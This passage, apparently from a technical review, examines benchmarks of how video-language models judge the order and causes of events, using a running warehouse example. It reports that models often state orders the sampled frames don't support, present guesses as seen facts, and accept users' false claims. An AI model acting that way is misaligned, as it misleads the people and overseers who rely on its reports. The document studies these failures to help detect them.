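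The first score, the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI), is the share of clips for which the reversed version gives the larger error. A generator with no sense of direction would score about 50%. But a high score could come from any regularity in how things move, such as cars driving forwards. A second score, the Causality Cognition Index (CCI), is meant to separate this from causal understanding:

CCI = RSI on clips with a visible cause and effect − RSI on clips without one

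A clip of a hammer shattering a vase counts as causal, while one of a car cruising along a road does not. If a generator's surprise score is higher for the reversed version in 70% of the causal clips and 60% of the others, its CCI is 10 points.

On 1,232 real videos, several generators had an RSI above 50%, but people who judged the direction of the same clips scored much higher. The two LTX-Video models and Hunyuan-Video ranked high on RSI but low on CCI, while the best CCI scores were mostly in the Wan and CogVideo families. A model can evidently be sensitive to time's direction without any extra sensitivity to causal events. These results cover only open generators, which don't answer questions, so they provide little direct evidence about video-language models.

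A positive CCI is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. Clips with a visible cause often show something breaking, spilling or falling. A system that has learned only how fragments and liquids usually move could detect that this motion is unusual in reverse, so it would have a positive CCI without connecting the hammer to the vase. Xie and colleagues limit their claim to visible cause and effect and don't test what would happen if someone intervened.

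That limit matters for claim 2, that the brush caused the fall. Whether the claim is true depends on whether the shelf was dry or oily, but recordings of the two cases from the front look the same. They still match after both are reversed or shuffled in the same way, so no test of this kind can show whether a model has the right cause.

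## Tests of whether the sampled frames establish an order

Suppose the warehouse recording lasts ten minutes and a model receives 32 evenly spaced frames, one every 18.75 seconds. The first frame, at 0:00, shows the strap fastened and the box on the shelf. The next, at about 0:19, shows the strap hanging loose and the box on the floor. These frames establish that the strap came off and the box fell, but not which happened first, because both events occurred between the same two frames. The forklift also brushed the rack in that interval, but it left no mark, so the frames don't even show that it happened. If a user asks which event came first, the model should withhold judgment and say that the frames don't establish the order.

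Cao and colleagues use a coverage ratio to describe when an event can slip between frames:

coverage ratio = event length × number of frames / video length

For the two-second brush, the ratio is 2 × 32 / 600, or about 0.11, and for the one-second fall it is about 0.05. Evenly spaced frames can miss an event whenever its ratio is below 1. In that case, if the sampling starts at a random point, the ratio is the chance that a frame lands in the event, so the sample would include the brush about 11% of the time.

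The ratio for the fall reaches 1 only with 600 frames, or one per second, which is Gemini's default rate. Sampling at that rate could still miss a slip lasting half a second. Many models can't take that many frames, and *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical limit at 256 or 512. Over an eight-hour shift, 512 frames are 56 seconds apart, so the ratio for the brush is below 0.04.

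Sampled frames can establish the order of events even when the ratio is low. A frame at 0:10 would show the strap loose and the box still on the shelf, which establishes the order of those two events without capturing either. When both events leave a lasting change, one frame between them is enough, provided other frames show the states before and after. The strap comes off seven seconds before the box falls, so about 86 frames over the ten minutes would be enough. The brush leaves no lasting change, so a frame has to capture it as it happens.

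### One question, four sets of frames

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, test whether models notice when the frames fall short. Their benchmark has 579 questions, each about two actions in a real video of people handling objects. In one video, a person opens a notebook and turns on a lamp, and the question is which happened first. For every question, the researchers chose four sets of frames:

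| Set | Frames | Correct answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Four, including the two that catch the actions | notebook first |
| L | Four, all from before or after both actions | withhold |
| K | The frames of L plus the two that catch the actions | notebook first |
| P | The frames of L plus two more from before or after | withhold |

H and L have the same number of frames, and so do K and P. If a model answers on H but withholds an answer on L, a shorter input can't be the reason. The sets in 30 of the 579 families don't follow this pattern, and their labels are based on what the frames show.

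An action counts as established if a frame shows it, or if two frames show a change that only this action could have made. A lit lamp in the first frame is not enough, because somebody may have switched it on before the recording began. The benchmark treats the order of two actions as open unless a frame shows one finished and the other not yet done. If the last frame shows shoes resting on a folded garment, the order is still open, even though most people would infer that the folding came first. Claude, an AI model, drafted the questions and labels, and at least two people checked each one. Two annotators who independently labelled 128 sets agreed completely on 125.

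The frames do not establish the order in 1,127 of the 2,316 sets. Of these, 277 establish neither action, 240 establish only one, and 610 establish both actions but not their order. The warehouse frames at 0:00 and 0:19 would belong in the group of 610 for a question about the strap and the fall, and in the group of 240 for a question about the brush and the fall.

Scoring has to reward ordering and withholding together, because a model that always withheld would be right on 48.7% of queries. Feng and colleagues ask each question twice per set, swapping the letters of the two answers so that a bias toward "A" doesn't raise the score. Their strictest score, the share of questions for which a model gets all eight answers right, is 1.2% for a model that always withholds.

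### Models that order well and withhold badly

The researchers tested sixteen configurations of open models and three closed models, which they queried in November 2026. In the prompt, they warned the models that neither action was guaranteed to have happened and told them to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order of both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these models and configurations. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, as the three closed models also did.

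| Model | Order shown | Order open | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, order open | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 68.3 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 20.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 93.3 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 69.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 69.5 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 | 33.0 |
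| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 90.5 |

The best open configuration, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, withholds judgment on 83.3% of the sets whose frames don't establish an order, while all three closed models do so on more than 90%. Ten of the twelve open models that ran without reasoning withhold judgment on less than half of these sets.

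The closed models seem to respond to the evidence in the frames, rather than answering "unclear" whenever there is a long gap in the middle. A few of the L and P sets happen to show the order despite the gap, and on those the closed models withheld judgment on only 1 to 9% of queries.

Most tests of temporal understanding are forced-choice, so the model must pick one of two orders. Such a test would rank MiniCPM-V4.7 slightly above Gemini 3.8 Flash, because MiniCPM is right on 93.9% of the frame sets that show the order and Gemini on 92.0%. It would not measure how often each model declines to choose when the frames don't establish the order, which MiniCPM does on 21.6% of such sets and Gemini on 96.9%.

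It would also give credit for guesses, which are better than chance. Feng and colleagues looked at thirteen open configurations and counted only answers in which the model chose the same action under both letterings. When the frames left the order open, the models chose the true first action in 58 to 84% of those answers. Without any images the figure was 41 to 63%, and no model's result was clearly different from 50%. So the frames contain hints, such as one object lying on top of another, that favour the true order without establishing it.

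An overseer might well find a guess about the order of events useful if the model labeled it as a guess. In these tests, the model gives the same unqualified answer whether it saw the order or inferred it from a hint. A judge who has to choose between answers without seeing the video could not tell which orders the model saw and which it inferred.

The results don't show how often ordinary sampling fails to establish the order of actions, because the researchers chose the frames to control the evidence. The benchmark covers only two actions in four or six frames and doesn't test claims about causes. Many of its videos come from one public collection, Perception Test, and nobody knows how much of that collection was in the models' training data.

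### Why one visible action draws an answer

Open models most reliably withhold a judgment about order when the frames show neither action. When the frames show one of the two actions, most of the models state an order. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B withholds judgment on 74.4% of the frame sets that show neither action and 6.5% of those that show one.

The two groups mostly come from different videos, so the researchers built 1,053 more sets of four frames for 400 of the questions, changing only which actions the frames established. When the frames for the same question showed one action instead of neither, the open models correctly withheld an answer less often, by 19 to 75 percentage points, except for LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, which almost never withholds one. For the closed models, the drop was 4 to 9 points.

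Open models also tend to put the visible action first. In the benchmark's one-action sets, the visible action came first 52.6% of the time, but the models put it first in 52 to 88% of the orders they gave. If one frame showed the box in mid-air and none showed the forklift, a model with this tendency would tend to report that the box fell before the brush, and claim 1 would look false.

These models often identify when an action is missing. In a separate query, six models without reasoning judged whether the frames established each action. Five of the six still gave an order for 69 to 100% of the one-action sets that they judged correctly. Because the two answers come from separate queries, they don't show a contradiction within a single response, but some responses do contain one. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning wrote that no frame showed one of the actions, then answered that the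 other had come first.

Feng and colleagues conclude that open models answer when the frames are relevant to the question, even if the frames are not sufficient to answer it. This describes the pattern well but does not explain it. Yu and colleagues suspect that training and testing contribute to it, because both usually reward a correct guess and mark an honest refusal as wrong.

A larger model does not necessarily do better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL withheld an answer about 15 points more often than the 8-billion one where both actions were visible, but about 16 points less often where only one was. Stronger prompt wording didn't help much either. The most explicit prompt raised Gemma 4's score to 94.5% on sets that left the order open but cut it to 18.8% on sets that showed the order, so its main effect was to make the model answer less often.

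Additional frames help when they come from inside the gap. Models that withheld correctly on L usually ordered K about as well as they ordered K in general. The two extra frames in P, which sit next to frames the model already has, changed little. An overseer can therefore treat a withheld answer as a sign that the model needs frames from inside the gap, rather than just more frames.

### How reasoning helps and how it misleads

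Four of the open configurations reason before answering, and each has a counterpart that doesn't. The reasoning version withheld more often in all four pairs, mostly when the frames showed one or both actions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, withholding rose 46 points when one action was visible, 45 when both were, and 5 when neither was. Greater caution alone doesn't explain the increase, because on sets that showed the order, "unclear" answers rose by at most four points and accuracy went up in every pair.

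Two of the pairs are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, so differences in training can't explain those gains. The detailed prompt may explain part of them, because it spells out what an answer requires and a model that reasons can go through those requirements one at a time. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between what a model identifies and what it answers. When Qwen3.8-27B had correctly identified the missing action, it still gave an order 69% of the time without reasoning and 13% with it.

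But reasoning can also produce an order that the frames don't establish. In some of the additional sets, the first frame comes just after one of the actions, so that action's result is already visible. One question asks whether a person first places a green or a red piece on the table. The green piece is there from the first frame, and the red one appears later. Qwen3.8-27B reasoned, "If red had been placed first, red would be present in frame 1," and concluded that green came first. The four reasoning configurations withheld on only 11 to 57% of such sets, compared with 61 to 86% of the other one-action sets. Switching reasoning on reduced Qwen3.8-27B's withholding on such sets from 42.8% to 24.0%.

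The frames don't show anybody placing the green piece, and it may have been there all day. If somebody did place it during the episode, they probably placed it before the red one. The same mistake could matter in the warehouse. If the strap is already loose in the first frame, a model might report that a worker released it before the box fell, when perhaps nobody had fastened it that morning. Claim 3, that the released strap made the fall possible, would then depend on an event that never happened.

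### When nobody tells the model to withhold

Feng and colleagues told every model exactly when to answer "unclear", which most users don't do. Three other benchmarks cover more than the order of events, and two of them show how much such an instruction matters.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses 1,404 pairs of test cases built on simulated physics videos, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable version hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too early for anyone to predict it. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question can't be answered, for instance because it asks about a ball of a colour that never appears. With an ordinary prompt, sixteen models withheld an answer on 3 to 49% of the unanswerable versions. On average, each model withheld more often when the question was faulty than when the footage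 was insufficient. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the models withheld on 34 to 86% of the unanswerable versions. One Gemini 3.1 Pro configuration increased its rate from 30% to 83%, while its needless refusals rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B could also often distinguish the answerable versions from the unanswerable ones. The model thus seems to detect the problem and answer anyway, much like the models that correctly reported a missing action and then gave an order.

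*VirtueBench* contains 1,328 questions about long videos, with human labels for whether each is answerable from 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 frames. The best of 25 models refused to answer in more than 70% of the unanswerable cases, and the worst in almost none. Removing the explicit instruction not to guess cut refusals by nearly half for most of the models that refused at all. The benchmark shows how a question can become answerable as frames are added, but its unanswerable inputs also tend to be shorter, so a model could be reacting to their length.

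*RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which old frames do harm. A camera leaves a workspace and comes back, and things may have moved while it was away. Across 22 models, the median rate of correct answers was 55.5% on answerable questions, and the median rate of withholding an answer was 30.3% on unanswerable ones. Removing the earlier frames made models more likely to withhold, but also led to more errors on questions that needed those frames. Models withheld far more often when the picture was poor (62.3%) than when the relevant moment was missing (26.6%). The gap between 0:00 and 0:19 is harder to notice than blur because it isn't visible in any frame.

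The *EvOrderBench* prompt told models to withhold an order if the frames did not support it, so the same models would probably give more unsupported orders in everyday use. This may be true even of the three closed models, which Feng and colleagues did not test without the instruction.

### A user who insists on an order

People who question a model about a recording often have their own view of what happened. Cao and colleagues tested what happens when the user asserts an order, such as "the brush came before the fall." They made 500 test videos for each number of frames, inserting two short clips of unrelated actions into a longer background video. Each video had a twin with the two actions swapped, so the same assertion was true of one and false of the other.

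They then shifted the sampling. With 16 frames, one starting point put a frame in each action, and a slightly later one missed both. When the frames miss both actions, the model receives identical frames from the twins, so it must accept the true claim and the false one equally often. This follows from the set-up and would hold for any model. Teaching a model to trust users less can't help here, because it would reject more true claims along with the false ones. Timestamps don't help either, because the only ones available belong to background frames.

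The informative results come from the frames that show both actions. When the user made no claim, five of nine small open models could identify the order, and the other four scored at or near 50%. The table lists the five, with accuracy calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Order right, no claim (%) | Accepts a true claim (%) | Accepts a false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 77 | 26 |
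| InternVL3.5-8B | 73 | 95 | 82 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76 | 98 | 93 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78 | 99 | 95 |
| Molmo2-8B | 83 | 99 | 87 |

Molmo2-8B identifies the order best but still accepts 87% of false claims. Only InternVL3-8B gives the frames much weight when they contradict the user. Replacing the two action frames with background left every model unable to identify the order. Replacing two other frames did not, so the models were getting the order from the action frames.

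The finding that four models can't read the order probably doesn't hold outside this set-up. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right on 80.9% of the sets that showed the order in *EvOrderBench*. Cao and colleagues gave it two relevant frames among fourteen background frames, and that dilution lowers accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 76% to about 52% when the number of frames rose from 16 to 24 with the same spacing, because the two actions made up a smaller part of the input. Cao and colleagues also tested no closed models.

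An overseer who suggests a conclusion to one of the four deferential models learns almost nothing when it agrees. Asking neutrally which event came first is better, but it doesn't show whether the sampled frames captured the events.

### The reversal test

Cao and colleagues propose a check that uses the model's own answers. The tests in the previous section reverse a video to find out what a model perceives, whereas this one reverses the sampled frames to decide whether to use its answer. For the brush and the fall, it works like this:

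1. Take several sets of frames from the video, each with a slightly different starting point.
2. For each set, ask the model which event came first, without mentioning the user's claim, and record the probability it gives to "the brush".
3. Put the same frames in reverse order and ask again.
4. Subtract the probability for the reversed frames from the one for the original frames, and average the differences over the sets. Call the result *R*.
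5. If *R* is 0.3 or more, report that the brush came first. If it is −0.3 or less, report that the fall came first. Accept the user's claim only if it matches.
6. If *R* lies in between, repeat the steps with more frames. If it is still in between at the largest number allowed, withhold.

Suppose a model is biased toward answering that forklifts touch racks before boxes fall. If the frames show neither event, it may give "the brush" a probability of 0.9 for both the original and the reversed frames. *R*, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0, and the test doesn't report an order. If the frames show both events, the model might give 0.95 for the original frames and 0.45 for the reversed ones. *R* is then 0.5, and the test reports that the brush came first. The subtraction cancels the bias and leaves the part of the answer that depends on the frames.

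For the five models that could read the order, the test answered 47 to 85% of videos and was right on 92 to 100% of those. With Molmo2-8B, it got 81% of all videos right and 4% wrong, and withheld an answer on 15%. When the same model had to answer every video from 32 frames, it got 78% right and 22% wrong. The test's main benefit is that it withholds an answer on most of the videos the model would otherwise get wrong. For the four models that couldn't read the order, it withheld an answer on 87 to 94% of videos. The threshold can be adjusted to how serious a wrong answer would be. For the five order-reading models together, a threshold of 0.1 gives answers on 90% of videos, with 88% of those answers right, and a threshold of 0.5 gives answers on 44%, with 99% right.

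The test also seems suited to detecting a model's tendency to name the visible action as the earlier one. In a side experiment, Cao and colleagues left only one of the two actions in the frames. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right about 75% of the time when the remaining action was the earlier one and about 28% when it was the later one. The researchers attribute this difference to where the action falls in the sample, but a model that names whichever action it can see would produce the same figures. Reversing the frames would not change its answer, so *R* would stay near zero.

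A model may have both events in its frames and identify their order correctly when asked neutrally, yet still agree with a user who insists on the opposite. The test does not catch this failure. With LLaVA-Video-7B, the test is right on 97% of the videos it answers, but the model accepts 95% of false claims put to it directly. A system that uses the test must therefore give the user the test's order instead of the model's reply.

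Reversal is also a less suitable test for events that change something. The clips in these videos show unrelated actions that remain recognisable in either order. If the warehouse frames were reversed, a question about the release and the fall would no longer describe them. Cao and colleagues note that their method extends to other judgments only where some change to the input flips the correct answer without altering what the model expects. It is hard to think of a rearrangement of the frames that would do this for claim 2, that the brush caused the fall.

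## Causal questions about real video

The answer key for a causal question about real video depends on somebody's judgment of what caused what, because nobody can go back to the moment a box fell, remove the forklift and film what happens instead. In several recent benchmarks, a language model drafted these judgments and people corrected them. The scoring matters as much as the answer key, because some scores give a model credit for finding the right events and don't change if it gets the causal link between them wrong.

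### Choosing a reason from a list

Many causal benchmarks are multiple-choice. NExT-QA, released in 2021, includes multiple-choice "why" and "how" questions about everyday videos. Suppose the question is why a box fell, and the options mention a forklift, a dog, a gust of wind and a child with a rope. If only the forklift appears in the video, a model can pick the right answer by recognising it, without knowing whether the forklift moved the box. This may partly explain why reversing the videos barely affects NExT-QA scores.

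Causal-VidQA followed in 2022. According to *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it has 21,716 multiple-choice questions and gives supporting clues only in words. An overseer who doubts an answer therefore has no specific time or place in the video to check.

CausalVQA (Foss and colleagues, 2025) has five kinds of question about real-world videos: descriptive, planning, anticipation, hypothetical and counterfactual. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best models did much worse on it than people, especially on anticipation and hypothetical questions. The answer to an anticipation question can be checked against the rest of the recording, without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, if a clip stops just before a box falls, the later footage shows the fall. Counterfactual questions can't be checked this way because they are about events that didn't happen.

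### Evidence with times and boxes

CaST-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, is closer to what the warehouse overseer receives. It has 2,066 questions about 1,015 videos averaging 14 seconds each. Each question comes with a causal chain of two or three pieces of evidence. Each piece has a start time, an end time, a sentence, and a box that follows the relevant person or object from second to second.

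Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the causes, and people accepted or revised them. The model first described the people and objects in each video, and seven professional annotators corrected the descriptions against the footage. Gemini then used the corrected descriptions and the video to write six questions per video, with answers and evidence. People reviewed the questions that passed two automatic filters, and about 40% of the original questions remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested on the remaining questions. Having written them may have helped it, although the filters were designed to remove questions that a model could answer without the evidence.

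In one example, the question is why a child on a balance bike stops moving between 0:01 and 0:08. The answer key gives the cause as somebody crouching next to the child and handling the child's shoe, and the effect as the child staying still. Both events are timestamped 0:01–0:08, so the timestamps don't show which came first. The child may have stopped because the adult crouched, or the adult may have crouched because the child had stopped with a loose shoe. An overseer who opens the clip will see both events and still have to decide between these explanations.

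### What masking the evidence shows

The second filter checks whether the evidence is complete:

1. Black out the subject of the question and everything marked as evidence.
2. Ask a model the question again, with "unable to determine" as an extra option.
3. If it still gives the right answer, discard the question.

This removes questions that a model can answer from the background or from evidence that Gemini didn't list. It doesn't test whether the marked events are connected. Suppose the question is why the box fell, and the answer key is that the forklift knocked it down. A model can't answer with the forklift and the box blacked out, so the question stays in the benchmark. It stays both for the dry shelf, where the key is right, and for the oily shelf, where the box was sliding anyway and the key is wrong. The question's reviewers would have seen the same frames in both cases.

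### Right answers with the evidence elsewhere

A model taking the test must choose one of six answers and cite its own evidence, giving times and box coordinates for every second. For each person or object in the reference evidence, Zhang and colleagues multiply the tIoU of the times by the average overlap of the boxes. They then average these products, counting zero for anything the model missed.

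The **faithful rate** is the share of all questions for which the model answers correctly and this average is at least 0.1. The **spurious rate** is the share for which the model answers correctly but nothing it cited reaches 0.1 on its own. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

| | Right answer | Faithful | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.89 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.34 | 7.60 | 42.26 |
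| GPT-5 | 46.32 | 12.68 | 32.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.60 | 9.97 | 33.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.30 | 2.76 | 42.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 23.14 | – | – |
| Guessing | 16.67 | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but in only 7.60% of its answers was it both correct and accurate in locating the evidence. GPT-5 got fewer answers right but located the evidence for more of them. These models all date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models would do.

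The low faithful rates probably overstate how often the models missed the relevant moment. The average piece of evidence lasts 5.65 seconds in a 13.68-second video, so a model that cited the whole video for every item, with boxes that at least touched the right people and objects, would have an average tIoU of about 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.22, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 0.28. Many of the models' boxes probably missed the target altogether, which sets the score for that item to zero even if the times are accurate. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models may attend to the right part of the video but fail to express it in coordinates. An overseer with the clip open could find the evidence from accurate times without a box.

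In another way, the faithful rate is generous, because an answer can count as faithful even if the model misses half of the causal chain. If the reference evidence is the forklift and the box, a model that locates the forklift with an overlap of 0.2 and misses the box completely gets an average of 0.1, and its answer counts as faithful.

Neither rate tests the causal link, because the answer format has no field in which a model says which event caused which. A model that chose the right option and located both events would get the same faithful rate even if its written explanation said the fall pulled the forklift into the rack. Zhang and colleagues do have a Gemini 2.5 model grade written explanations, partly for whether causes come before effects. The grader's instructions include the reference reasoning but no video, so it can check only whether an explanation is coherent and agrees with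 that reasoning. Every model scored highest for logical consistency and lowest for covering the evidence.

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) scores the causal links in a model's reasoning. For its benchmark, CausalPhys, experts drew a causal graph for each of more than 3,000 questions about videos and images. A metric measures how well the model's written reasoning matches the links in that graph. A model that reverses cause and effect should lose points, though the overseer still has to trust the experts' graph.

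Difficulty finding the relevant events accounts for much of the gap between models and humans on CaST-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the reference evidence, after removing any wording that gave away the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.34% to 75.61%, and GPT-5's from 46.32% to 71.88%. Gemini's score was still 16 points below the human score. That remaining gap includes any difficulty it has connecting the events, but also the effect of "near-miss" options, which differ from another option in a single detail.

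Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on counterfactual questions, answering 34.54% correctly, compared with 56.83% of questions about why or how something happened. In one counterfactual question, a person in a black jacket looks ahead and stops as a car crosses their path. According to the answer key, they would have walked into the car's path if they had not looked. This answer is sensible, but it assumes that looking made the person stop and that they would not have heard the engine.

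### Which earlier events caused the last one?

*MECD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a video's events in order, each as a clip with a caption, so the model doesn't have to find them. It only has to classify each earlier event as a cause of the last one or not. The score is the share of these yes-or-no judgments that match the answer key, so it tests the causal link directly. *MECD+* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the collection to 1,438 videos with at least four events each.

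GPT-4 drafted the answer key, five annotators revised it, and the majority decided the final labels. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 among the annotations and take it as a sign of objectivity. But people who start from the same draft tend to agree, so the figure may overstate how often five people working alone would name the same causes. However, GPT-4 matched only 65% of the final labels when it took the test, so either the annotators changed many of its drafts or it answered differently when prompted as a test-taker.

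| | Agreement with the key (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a cause" | 57.61 |
| GPT-4, captions only | 64.88 |
| GPT-4o, captions and pictures | 65.51 |
| VideoChat2, trained on the task | 68.58 |
| VGCM, the researchers' own model | 71.28 |
| People, captions only | 83.50 |
| People, video only | 87.02 |
| People, both | 87.19 |

People who read only the captions scored within four points of people who also watched the video. So most of the labels match what a sensible reader would infer from a list of events. An overseer who reads only text could therefore do nearly as well as one who watches, but a high score is weak evidence that a model detected anything in the footage that connects the events.

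In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025), language models make nearly all of the causal judgments. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 assess pairs of actions from a video. One uses common sense to rank the pairs by how likely they are to be causally linked. Two others analyse each proposed link and look for flaws in the analysis, and the fourth decides whether to accept the link. Language models then write counterfactual questions from the resulting graph. People checked some of the links, but the answer key is still based on what language models rated as plausible.

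The model would also be less reliable on ordinary footage than its MECD score suggests. Annotators removed videos with few causal links, including about three quarters of the videos from one source, so 42% of the event pairs in the test are causal. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 10% for everyday video collections. Their model correctly labels 68.63% of the causal pairs and 73.01% of the non-causal pairs, so about 65% of the causal links it reports on the test match the answer key. If the same two rates held where 10% of pairs are causal, only 22% of the links it reported would be correct. Human volunteers correctly labelled 85.66% of the causal pairs and 88.32% of the non-causal pairs, but even for them the share would fall to about 45%.

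### Does prediction reveal the cause?

The model, VGCM, is based on the idea behind Granger tests, that a cause should help to predict its effect. It predicts the last event from all the earlier ones, then repeats the prediction with one earlier event blanked out. If the two predictions differ clearly, the blanked event counts as a cause.

This test fails when two events have a common cause. The lamp described earlier flashes only when something knocks the rack hard enough to bring down an unstrapped box. Suppose half of all brushes against the rack are that hard, and a model has learned this from past recordings. The earlier events are a brush and a flash, and the last event is the box's fall.

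- With both events visible, the model predicts the fall with certainty.
- With the flash blanked out, it knows only that a forklift brushed the rack, so the chance of a fall drops to 50%.
- With the brush blanked out, it can tell from the flash that there was a hard knock, so the prediction stays at 100%.

The test names the flash as the cause and clears the brush, which is exactly backwards.

Events that predict an effect without causing it create the same problem. If a worker sees the box tipping and shouts a warning, the shout is an excellent predictor of the fall. Chen and colleagues give a milder example from cooking, where people often add oil before vegetables, but adding the oil doesn't cause them to add the vegetables. They also describe the opposite error, using the example of someone who takes an exam, submits the paper and gets a grade. Because submitting the paper already predicts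 the grade, the causal test may wrongly rule out taking the exam as a cause.

VGCM includes several corrections for these problems. For example, when it blanks out a dog entering a room, it still receives a sentence saying that there is a dog, so only the information about the event is removed. For chains like the one in the graded test, it adjusts its predictions for the events on either side of the blanked one and uses a line of reasoning written by GPT-4. With these adjustments, agreement with the answer key rose from 67.0% to 71.2%.

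Besides prediction, VGCM relies on the annotators' labels, which were used to train the part that gives the final verdict. That part could have learned from the labels that lamps don't knock over boxes, in which case the causal knowledge comes from the annotators and not from the masking. Chen and colleagues argue that Granger's method suits video because a video is a continuous, deterministic and complete system. The warehouse recording is not complete in this sense, because a camera facing the rack can't show the box creeping towards the camera.

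They also assembled 100 examples in which no event causes another, including some where one event regularly follows another or is only a precondition for it. VGCM was right in 76.23% of cases, so it reported a causal link in about one in four. GPT-4o was right in 60.41%.

### When the link is taken for granted

In *CausalStep*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divide 100 videos, averaging seven minutes, into segments at points where they judge that one event leads to the next. GPT-4o wrote questions from descriptions of the segments, and people reviewed them. A model sees two neighbouring segments at a time and answers a multiple-choice question about the causal relation between them. If it answers incorrectly, its chain of questions breaks and it has to start again with a simpler question about what the segment shows.

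| | Whole video without an error (%) | What a segment shows (%) | Isolated causal questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 | 92.0 | 76.8 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 85.2 | 39.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 48 | 84.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-27b | 29 | 77.7 | 26.3 |

A model needs to get roughly 93% of the steps right to have an even chance of finishing a video of average length without an error. In isolation, o4-mini answered only 39.8% of the causal questions correctly. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of weak causal reasoning. However, they define the score as accuracy when the model sees only the current segment, but later describe the input as a pair of segments. If the definition is right, the model didn't see the cause, so its low score is unsurprising. The human score would then be more surprising, because people would have picked the right cause 76.8% of the time from only its effect and the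 list of options.

Every question presupposes that one segment led to the next, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that two neighbouring events are unrelated. An overseer needs a model to notice this, because a summary that joins events with "so" and "because" can imply causal links that don't exist.

*VCRBench* (Sarkar and Etemad, 2025) also assumes its causal links. Sarkar and Etemad cut the main steps out of 365 instructional videos and joined each video's steps in shuffled order. A model has to put them back in the order that completes the task. For lemonade, the order is to cut the lemon, squeeze it, pour the juice and water into a pitcher, stir, and pour a glass. Annotators used WikiHow, a how-to website, as a reference for choosing the steps, and grouped consecutive steps that don't depend on each other. People got the complete order right for 96.4% of the videos.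 Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, the best of more than 20 models, scored 58.0%, GPT-4o scored 29.0%, and guessing scored 7.8%.

The score measures whether a model puts the steps in the right order, which it can do from a recipe without working out why the lemon has to be cut first. Sarkar and Etemad conclude that models rely mainly on knowledge of language on this task. Most models could identify about 80% of the individual steps. Accuracy rose by up to 25.2 points when models named the steps before ordering them.

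In VCRBench, the usual order of events is also the right answer, so a model could do well on it and still tend to report the usual order when a video shows a different one, as Ahn and colleagues found.

### When one event makes another possible

The benchmarks also differ in how they classify enabling claims, such as claim 3, that the released strap made the fall possible. VidSitu, Sadhu and colleagues' collection of movie clips, has separate labels for causing and enabling. In MECD, a mere precondition counts as "not a cause". In CaST-Bench, the instructions for Gemini list enabling conditions among the causes that can answer a "why" question.

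An answer that names the strap as the cause could therefore be correct under CaST-Bench's labels and wrong under MECD's for the same video. A model trained on one collection's labels will probably learn to use "cause" as that collection does. An overseer who reads that the strap "did not cause" the fall should check whether this means the strap made no difference.

MECD's examples show how hard such a rule is to apply. MECD doesn't count a dog's entry into a room as a cause of its later run towards the camera, although the dog could not have run there without entering. It does count taking a test as a cause of the grade, arguing that nobody could have submitted the paper without taking the test first. Each earlier event is necessary for the later one, so annotators have to rely on their own sense of what counts as a cause, as they do in VidSitu.

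*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) separates "cause", "enable" and "prevent" in its questions, but it uses simulated scenes. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) describes Causal Plan, a benchmark for real videos of people carrying out tasks. The benchmark records what each step requires, what it changes, and whether it enables the next step, with an explanation that matches the effect of the first step to a requirement of the second. For example, if a mechanic removes a cover and then takes out a belt, the effect of the first step is that the belt is exposed, and the requirement of the second is that the mechanic can reach it.

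That explanation gives an overseer more to check than a bare label does. One clip can show the belt covered before the first step and exposed after it. The claim that the belt can't come out with the cover on is about the machine, and the overseer could check it in a manual. But the yes-or-no links cover only neighbouring steps. If the mechanic cuts the power, removes the cover and then reaches in, cutting the power matters mainly to the third step, and the overseer would have to find that dependence in the list of requirements.

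### Steps that somebody skipped

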